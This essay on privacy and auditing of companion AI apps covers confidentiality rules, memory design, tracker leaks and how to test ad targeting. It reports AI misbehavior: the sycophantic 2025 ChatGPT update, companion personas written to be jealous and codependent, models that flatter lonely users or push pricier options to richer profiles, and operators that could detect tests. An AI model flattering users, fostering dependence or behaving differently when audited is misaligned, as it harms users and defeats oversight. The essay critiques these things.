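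These documents protect users less than they seem to. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and that the Spec describes only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory. A rule about when to mention a pregnancy doesn't limit how long the company stores that information. Some commitments, such as being open about the important rules behind a model's behavior, cover only OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to be open too but doesn't require it, so if Sam runs on an OpenAI model, Sam's operator can keep its instructions for Sam secret.

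Dedicated companion apps publish much less about how their characters should behave. Character.AI and Replika have terms of service, privacy policies and safety pages, but neither seems to have published anything as detailed as the Spec on how a character should use what people confide. Character.AI does tell users to treat what characters say as fiction. That warning might lead a careful user to doubt a character's promise of confidentiality, but she wouldn't learn from it who can read the chat.

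A companion's unpublished instructions can be very different from what the company would say in public. In 2025, users extracted the instructions for Ani, a companion in xAI's Grok app. The instructions described Ani as extremely jealous and in a codependent relationship with the user. Some people may enjoy this behavior as role-play, but they should be able to find out that the operator wrote it.

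### Making the promises true

Even with published rules, Denise has to take the operator's word that it follows them. Guo and colleagues point out a similar weakness in Reconsider: the model receives the whole history, including the parts it should ignore. To rule out a forbidden use, separate software would have to remove those memories before the prompt reaches the model. Engineers can build other promises into a product in much the same way.

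The operator can't misuse chats that it never receives. Small language models can run on a phone or laptop, and if Sam ran on Denise's phone, the operator would have no transcript to train on, sell or give to a court. But small models are less capable than the ones in data centers, and if Denise lost her phone, she could lose Sam's memory too. Her husband's lawyer could still ask her for the chats.

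A larger model has to run on the operator's servers, and ordinary encryption protects a message only on its way there, because the model needs readable text. Confidential computing extends the protection to the server. In a typical design:

1. The server runs the model in a sealed-off area that the hardware protects, even from the operator's engineers.
2. Denise's phone asks the hardware for a signed statement of which software is running there, and checks it against a public list.
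3. If the software matches, the phone encrypts her message so that only the sealed-off area can read it.
4. The model replies, and the software erases the readable text.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works roughly like this, and Google and Meta have since built similar systems. Researchers have broken some hardware protections of this kind by physically tampering with the machine, so the design makes snooping much harder but not impossible. Homomorphic encryption goes further by computing on text without decrypting it, but it is too slow for ordinary chats with a large model.

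Encryption can also make deletion more reliable. If only a key on Denise's phone can unlock the notes the operator stores, she can make every copy unreadable, including the backups, by destroying the key.

Another option is to let memories expire. One of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed would have preferred a companion not to remember a passing mood at all, but added that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough." MemoryBank, a system designed for AI companions, imitates human forgetting with the formula

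R = e^(−t/S)

where R is how well the system retains a memory, t is the time since it last came up, and S is its strength. Strength starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the memory comes up. If we measure t in days, a detail that never comes up again falls to about 5% after three days. A detail that has come up four more times has a strength of 5, so three days later it is still at about 55%.

This is a sensible way to remember someone's favorite band, but it would also preserve whatever Denise talks about most when she is miserable. A low score only makes the system less likely to retrieve a note, so to protect her privacy the operator has to delete both the note and the message it came from. A fixed expiry date would be simpler. For instance, the note about the custody hearing could expire a month after the hearing.

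Christakis combines several of these protections in a proposed Sealed Mode, a clearly labeled option in an app, such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". It would bar the use of conversations for training or advertising and minimize human access to them. It would also keep them out of the rest of the service, limit how long the company stores them, and use encryption to enforce the limits. The temporary chats that many assistants offer provide less protection. They generally stay out of the user's history and out of training, but the company can still store them for a while and access them for security and to prevent abuse.

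Christakis doesn't prescribe a particular design and says the recommendations need testing. One problem is that people have to choose the mode before they confide. Denise might first mention the wine while asking how to word an email to her lawyer. A general assistant could offer to move a conversation into Sealed Mode when it turns personal. A companion app should probably seal every chat by default, since people go there to confide.

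None of these designs changes whose interests the replies serve.

### Confidentiality and suicide

If a companion AI keeps every conversation private, it also shuts out people who could help. Suicidal crises often pass, so someone who intervenes at the right moment may save a life. People still go to therapists even though therapists break confidentiality when a patient is in serious danger.

But some people, like the respondent to Elon University's survey who feared inpatient treatment, might tell nobody if they expected the operator to call someone. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them would not have attempted suicide that week. Sending the police to all of them would be impossible, and a police visit can frighten or endanger the person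 it is meant to help.

The system can ask directly about suicide, give a crisis line's number, encourage the person to put distance between themselves and anything dangerous, and keep talking, all without telling anyone else. An operator could also let people choose a contact and agree on what the message would say while they are well. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering letting people name an emergency contact. Denise might pick her sister and have the app send only "Please call Denise now", without mentioning the wine or the debt.

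That leaves people who describe an immediate plan and have named nobody. An operator that makes an exception for them has to tell them before they confide, or it breaks the first norm. Some people would then stay silent and miss help the chatbot could have given them. Without an exception, some people would die whom an outsider could have saved. Nobody has good data on which group is larger, so operators and legislators can reasonably disagree about whether to make the exception, but the rule should be clear enough that users don't guess wrong about it.

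### Personal help and minimal memory

Suppose Denise stops drinking in October and later asks Sam, her companion AI, for a dinner recipe. If the system has kept nothing about her, Sam may suggest a risotto made with two glasses of white wine. Guo and colleagues likewise say of their own instructions that a reply that uses no personal context can ignore a limit the user expects it to respect.

The system can often store a restriction without the reason for it. "Don't suggest alcohol" is enough for choosing a recipe, and it would do Denise less damage at a custody hearing than "drinks most of a bottle of wine most nights and is hiding it". Operators could treat many sensitive facts this way, for example by storing "avoid late appointments" instead of a diagnosis.

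The shorter note is inadequate when the user wants to return to the full story. If Denise wants to talk in December about how far she has come, a companion that knows only her recipe preferences can't be much help as a confidant. She should be able to keep the full account, ideally encrypted with a key that only she holds. The default matters more for people who have never looked at the settings, and the short note seems safer for them.

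### Adult choice and protection from dependence

Suppose Denise tells Sam that she is tired of her family's opinions and wants to talk only to Sam for a while. On choices in general, the new Spec tells models to help people reflect but not to decide for them. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. But OpenAI's section on real-world ties tells models not to encourage isolation. Sam could satisfy both by asking once whether there is anyone she would miss, then accepting her answer. If it told her to ring her sister every night, she might reasonably feel insulted and could switch to an app with weaker safeguards.

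There is a good case for letting adults use companions as they choose. The trials found little average harm, many people value their companions, and adults are free to spend their evenings on other things that do them no good. But people don't always choose in the moment what they want overall, and some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. An operator that profits from this pattern is also a poor judge of whether a user has chosen freely.

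OpenAI is more protective of teenagers than of adults. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because their developmental needs differ from adults'. OpenAI revised its guidance on relationships with teenagers in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Applying the same limits to everyone would mean treating Denise, who is 46, as if she had a teenager's developmental needs.

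A better approach for adults is to restrict the operator more than the user. Denise could choose a warm or romantic companion and talk to it for as long as she liked, but the operator couldn't have it plead with her to stay or criticize her sister to keep Denise to itself. She could also ask in the morning for a midnight cutoff, and Sam could remind her of it at midnight but let her carry on if she insisted. For people who want a firmer limit, the operator should offer one that they can't lift until the next day, as long as the crisis line still works after midnight.

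## How can outsiders check what these systems do?

Suppose a companion AI's operator promises never to choose ads based on what users confide. A user who sees a loan offer can't tell whether the operator broke its promise or showed everyone the same ad. An auditor could find out by setting up hundreds of accounts and comparing the ads they receive.

Auditors have several ways to examine a companion AI, and each misses things that another can show.

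| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts with invented users | Whether one known fact changes replies, memories or ads | How the product treats real people, and why |
| Data donation | What real people confided and what the company's export contains | Anything the company leaves out of the export |
| Network traffic analysis | What a user's browser sends to other companies | What the operator does with data on its own servers |
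| Scripted benchmarks | How a model replies to a fixed set of messages | The operator's instructions, stored memories and long relationships |
| Inspection from inside | Hidden profiles, training goals, business targets and staff access | Whatever the operator keeps outside the agreed scope |

Most audits of real platforms happen from outside, because companies don't cooperate and the law limits what researchers may do, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026).

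### Invented users and real ones

Jarin and colleagues used invented users to find stored facts that were missing from the memory page. They spent about 400 hours collecting data for just two invented users, partly because commercial chatbots have defenses against automated use.

Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake, since a company that noticed might treat them differently. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes this as a way to keep results realistic. However, many services' terms forbid fake accounts.

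Data donation lets researchers study people who have really confided in a chatbot, rather than invented users. Dash and colleagues used the records of people who had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. This requirement excluded light users, and people with the most to hide may have been the least willing to take part. The method also depends on what the company puts in the exported file, and Zaman and Hoque found that OpenAI's export apparently no longer includes saved notes.

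### Watching what leaves the browser

A chatbot's web page often contains small programs from advertising and analytics companies. These trackers run in the user's browser, so a researcher can record what the browser sends them. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues did this on 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). On most of the general-purpose sites, they opened an account, asked about the weather in one chat and for a dentist in another, and switched between the two chats. Trackers received the chats' titles on 21 of the 42 sites and the user's exact words on nine.

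Bekos and colleagues think the trackers pick up these titles inadvertently. Trackers on news sites collect page titles to record which articles people open. A chatbot's software writes a title that summarizes the conversation, so a tracker there collects the summary. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or messages, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address. A tracker on one of those 11 sites could link Denise's address to a title like "Hiding drinking before custody hearing".

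In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent 20 chatbots one message, "pregnancy test near me". Three passed readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which lets website owners replay what visitors saw and did. Character.AI gave at least one outside company the chat's web address, but the researchers didn't find it sending any of the text. Private chat modes, where available, substantially reduced tracking.

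Refusing cookies seems to help much less. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that, in tests by the Spanish research institute IMDEA, about 81% of outside services stayed active after the user refused them.

A chatbot that contacts no outside companies isn't necessarily more private. Jazlan and colleagues saw Gemini contact none, but Google has its own analytics and advertising businesses. Copilot sent its Clarity data through Microsoft's own web address. Sam's operator could likewise collect Denise's messages on its server and pass them on from there, and nobody watching her browser would see this. Bekos, Jazlan and their colleagues tested only websites, so their results may not apply to phone apps.

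### Scoring how a companion behaves

INTIMA, a benchmark that Kaffee and colleagues released in 2025, tests how models reply to people who treat them as companions. The researchers studied 53 detailed Reddit posts about such relationships and picked out recurring behaviors, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people. They had three language models write 368 messages showing 31 of these behaviors. In one message, the user tells the chatbot that only it truly understands them.

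Another model, Qwen-3, graded the replies. It rated each one low, medium or high on four traits that reinforce companionship:

- agreeing with or flattering the user too much
- claiming human feelings or experiences
- keeping the user talking
- presenting the AI as better than other people

It also rated four traits that maintain boundaries:

- sending the user to other people
- admitting that it can't replace a professional
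- pointing out that it is a program
- declining a human role

All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini in between. The models rarely presented themselves as better than people. Claude was the most likely to decline a human role when users talked about love or friendship, but it set about as few boundaries as Gemma-3 when they described loneliness or grief. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. Claude's results fit this conclusion better than those of o3-mini, which set more boundaries with vulnerable users than Claude did.

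Claude didn't clearly do worse. When a user mentioned anxiety and depression and called the chats a lifesaver, Claude replied that those feelings were valid, while Phi-4 suggested also seeing a professional. A good friend might do both, and would probably start with Claude's reply. A model could get a high boundary score just by being cold, so INTIMA describes a model's manner better than it measures safety.

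INTIMA also tests a single reply to a single message. Denise talks to a model that has the operator's instructions for playing Sam and months of her chats to draw on, so it may behave very differently. De Freitas and colleagues recorded how actual companion apps replied to goodbyes, so their audit is a better guide to what users see. The four models in INTIMA are also well out of date.

Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that the grades depend on the grading model's biases. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a later project, applies INTIMA's labels to conversations in which invented people disclose personal things. It uses three grading models and takes the most common grade. The models gave three different grades only about 1.6% of the time, while chance alone would produce 22% (6 of the 27 possible combinations), so the grades clearly weren't random. But if all three models fail to distinguish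 warmth from flattery, they will agree and still be wrong, and only a comparison with human graders would reveal the error.

An auditor could also write a benchmark based on the norms for companions. In one test, the auditor might ask Sam fifty times, in different words, whether anyone else can read the chat, then compare the answers with the operator's privacy policy. Grading these answers would take far less judgment than deciding whether a reply is too warm.

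### Who sees ads on ChatGPT?

Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* in August 2026. They describe it as the first empirical study of advertising in a chatbot's user interface. In a later Brookings article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), three of them discussed who sees the ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighborhood demographics. They ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

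That is fewer than three ads per 100 conversations. Kitson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that SE Ranking, a marketing software firm, tested 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of them. How often ads appear evidently depends heavily on what the tester asks about.

Accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. This sounds tiny, but it compounds. For an account representing a neighborhood where the median income is $50,000 higher, the odds are

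0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

times as high, or about 64% lower. Rounding matters here too. If the unrounded figure is anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, the odds could be between 53% and 72% lower.

The study is less precise than its number of conversations suggests, because income varied only among the 91 accounts. The researchers found no significant link between race and ads, but caution that the sample was too small to settle the question. They also can't say why poorer accounts got more ads. Advertisers might have targeted those accounts, or their conversations might have differed in ways that attracted ads.

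The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. This fits OpenAI's assurances about how it displays ads, but doesn't show that advertising has no effect on the answers. The ad system has also grown a lot since then. OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that tens of thousands of advertisers were using it by August 31.

Income is hard to signal to a platform without stating it, so *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used the price of the device as a stand-in for it. In an audit of a companion AI, an invented user can tell the AI directly that she is in debt.

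### Testing one secret

To learn whether an operator uses confided debts to choose ads, an auditor could do the following:

1. Set up two groups of adult accounts with the same plan, location and settings, including memory and personalized ads.
2. Have every account chat for a week about the same things. In one group, each user confides that she owes $19,000 on her credit cards. In the other, she confides that she owed $19,000 but has paid it off.
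3. Three days later, start a new chat in every account and ask for a quick weeknight dinner.
4. Record whether a loan offer appears.

Both groups mention credit cards, so any difference should come from the debt, not the topic. The new chat matters because the current conversation also affects which ads appear, as OpenAI confirms in *Ads in ChatGPT*. If the user mentioned her debt and then asked about dinner in the same chat, a loan offer would show only that the system used the current conversation.

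Suppose 5% of the accounts without debt see a loan offer, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 10%. Too few accounts could miss a real difference. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of accounts needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

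where p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives

n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.05² ≈ 435

so the auditor needs about 870 accounts in all.

If 22 accounts without debt and 44 with debt saw a loan offer, the rates would be 5.1% and 10.1%. The difference would be statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points. The auditor could be fairly sure that debt raised the rate without knowing precisely by how much.

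Detecting smaller effects takes many more accounts, about 8,200 per group for a rise from 5% to 6%. Loan offers after a question about dinner may also be much rarer than 5%, since Lurie and colleagues saw fewer than three ads of any kind per 100 conversations. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 accounts per group, even though the rate doubles.

An account that gets one loan offer may be more likely to get another, so asking 435 questions from one account gives the auditor less information than asking one question from each of 435 accounts. If the auditor asks ten questions from each account and the correlation between an account's results is 0.1, the audit needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many conversations, or about 827 per group, spread over 83 accounts.

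### What could go wrong with the test

The operator might change its model or advertising rules during an audit. According to Southern (2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*), OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August 2026 and began allowing some finance ads. If the auditor tested the accounts without debt before such a change and the accounts with debt after it, the debt would seem to have caused the loan offers.

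Advertisers also compete for each ad space. *CHO-Bench* (2026) describes how ChatGPT ranks ads by how well they match the conversation and then holds an auction. A lender that has spent its budget by noon therefore won't have ads in the afternoon. The auditor can address both problems by testing one account from each group at almost the same moment, in random order.

The operator might also notice hundreds of new accounts asking about dinner. It could block them, show them no ads or, if it were dishonest, treat them better than real users. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. So if no loan offers appear, the auditor should finish by having every account ask for a comparison of personal loans. If even that brings up no loan ads, the auditor can't conclude anything from the test about how the operator uses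 secrets. A few volunteers could repeat the test on their own long-standing accounts, which the operator would find harder to recognize as part of a test.

A clear difference between the groups would show that the operator's system used the information about debt. It wouldn't show whether an employee decided to target people in debt or the software had learned that they click on loan offers. If the operator had promised not to use confidences for ads, it would have broken the promise either way.

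Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models fictional profiles of richer and poorer users in 325,000 runs, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to the wealthy profiles that cost an average of $198 more. An auditor who counted only labeled ads would miss this difference. But the researchers supplied the profiles, so the experiment can't show whether a product would collect and use such facts unprompted.

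Auditors could use the same method to check some of OpenAI's other promises. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that ads wouldn't be eligible to appear near topics like health, mental health or politics during its test. Auditors can test this promise by raising those topics and counting the ads. But nobody can confirm from a chat window that OpenAI keeps chats and memories from advertisers.

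### What only an insider can see

An inspector with access to the operator's databases could check whether Denise's account has a depression score and, if so, which teams and systems use it. Without that access, outsiders can only guess from changes in the replies that a score exists.

Training goals are just as hard to see from outside. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users could see the flattery, but they learned about one likely cause only because OpenAI explained it. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which seems to have weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Small trials with users had looked good, but some of OpenAI's own testers had felt something was slightly off. An inspector could have read about the trial results and the testers' concerns before the release.

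Engagement targets appear in planning documents, staff bonuses and the results of experiments on users. If Sam's operator tested two ways of saying goodnight and kept the one that made conversations eight minutes longer, the record of that decision would show whose interests the reply served. Without that record, an outsider could measure the extra time but couldn't prove it was why the operator chose the reply.

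Outsiders have almost no way to see when a company's staff access users' data. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the camera company Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women over several months before a colleague noticed. A test account would not have revealed this, but a log of who opened which recording, and why, could have exposed it quickly if somebody had checked it.

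### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the largest AI companies have recently given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

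It is unclear whether either arrangement covers user data. These groups are best known for studying how models behave and work internally, which doesn't require looking up what a product has stored about someone like Denise. Being able to question staff and inspect models doesn't imply permission to open customers' chats, and most users would be alarmed if it did. For now, nobody should assume these assessors check hidden profiles, deleted memories or advertising data.

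The arrangements are still a useful model for auditing companions. An assessor who works beside the staff can ask why a target changed or request a document that the company didn't think to offer. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Dedicated companion apps don't seem to have such assessors, and a company losing as much money as Character.AI is unlikely to accept them voluntarily.

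### Who should pay, and who may publish?

The operator should probably pay for audits, since it profits from the product, but it shouldn't choose the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms pay for an independent audit every year, but each platform hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report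 falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Companion operators could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Each operator's payment would have to depend on its number of users, or small apps couldn't afford it.

Auditors also need to be free to publish bad news. An operator can reasonably ask for users' personal details to be removed from a report and for a few weeks to fix a leak before criminals read about it. It shouldn't be able to remove a finding because it is embarrassing, and the report should mark each cut and give the reason. An open-ended delay would be nearly as bad as a veto, because companion apps change so quickly that a report published a year late would describe a different product.

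Outside researchers have less protection. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with the help of volunteers, saying they had broken its data collection rules. Legislators could protect researchers who use test accounts or donated data, as long as they follow ethical rules and keep the data secure.

### Checking without reading

An audit meant to protect Denise's privacy could expose her confession to another stranger. Data donation already involves some of this exposure. Dash and colleagues read some of the donors' saved notes and sent the notes to GPT-4o for labeling. OpenAI already had those notes, but using another company's model would have shared them with someone new. Researchers can avoid sharing notes with another company by running an open model on their own computers.

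An inspector inside the company can test how it handles confidences without reading any from real users. She could create an account for an invented user, confide an unusual fact, such as a debt of exactly $19,437, and then delete the account. A month later, she could search the operator's databases, backups, training files and advertising profiles for that debt. This would show where the fact went and whether deletion worked. It could also settle whether the stored facts that Jarin and colleagues detected came from a hidden profile or from old chats.

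Some questions concern real users, such as how many have a depression score that they can't see. The inspector can write a query that runs on the operator's computers and returns only a total. The system should refuse to report very small totals. If only one woman in a small town has a drinking problem and a custody hearing, for example, that count would identify Denise. Large totals can also reveal information about one person. If a query finds 1,000 users with a score, and the same query without Denise finds 999, the inspector learns that she has one. Adding a little random noise to each total prevents this and barely affects the audit.

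Sometimes an auditor has to read conversations, for example to judge whether a companion handled suicidal messages well. She could start with invented conversations. Before showing her real ones, the operator could ask users for permission and remove names, then let her read only the passages she needs, on a computer that doesn't allow copying. Users should be able to refuse some or all of a request without losing anything. Denise, for example, might let an auditor read what Sam replied when she said goodnight, but not what she said about the wine.
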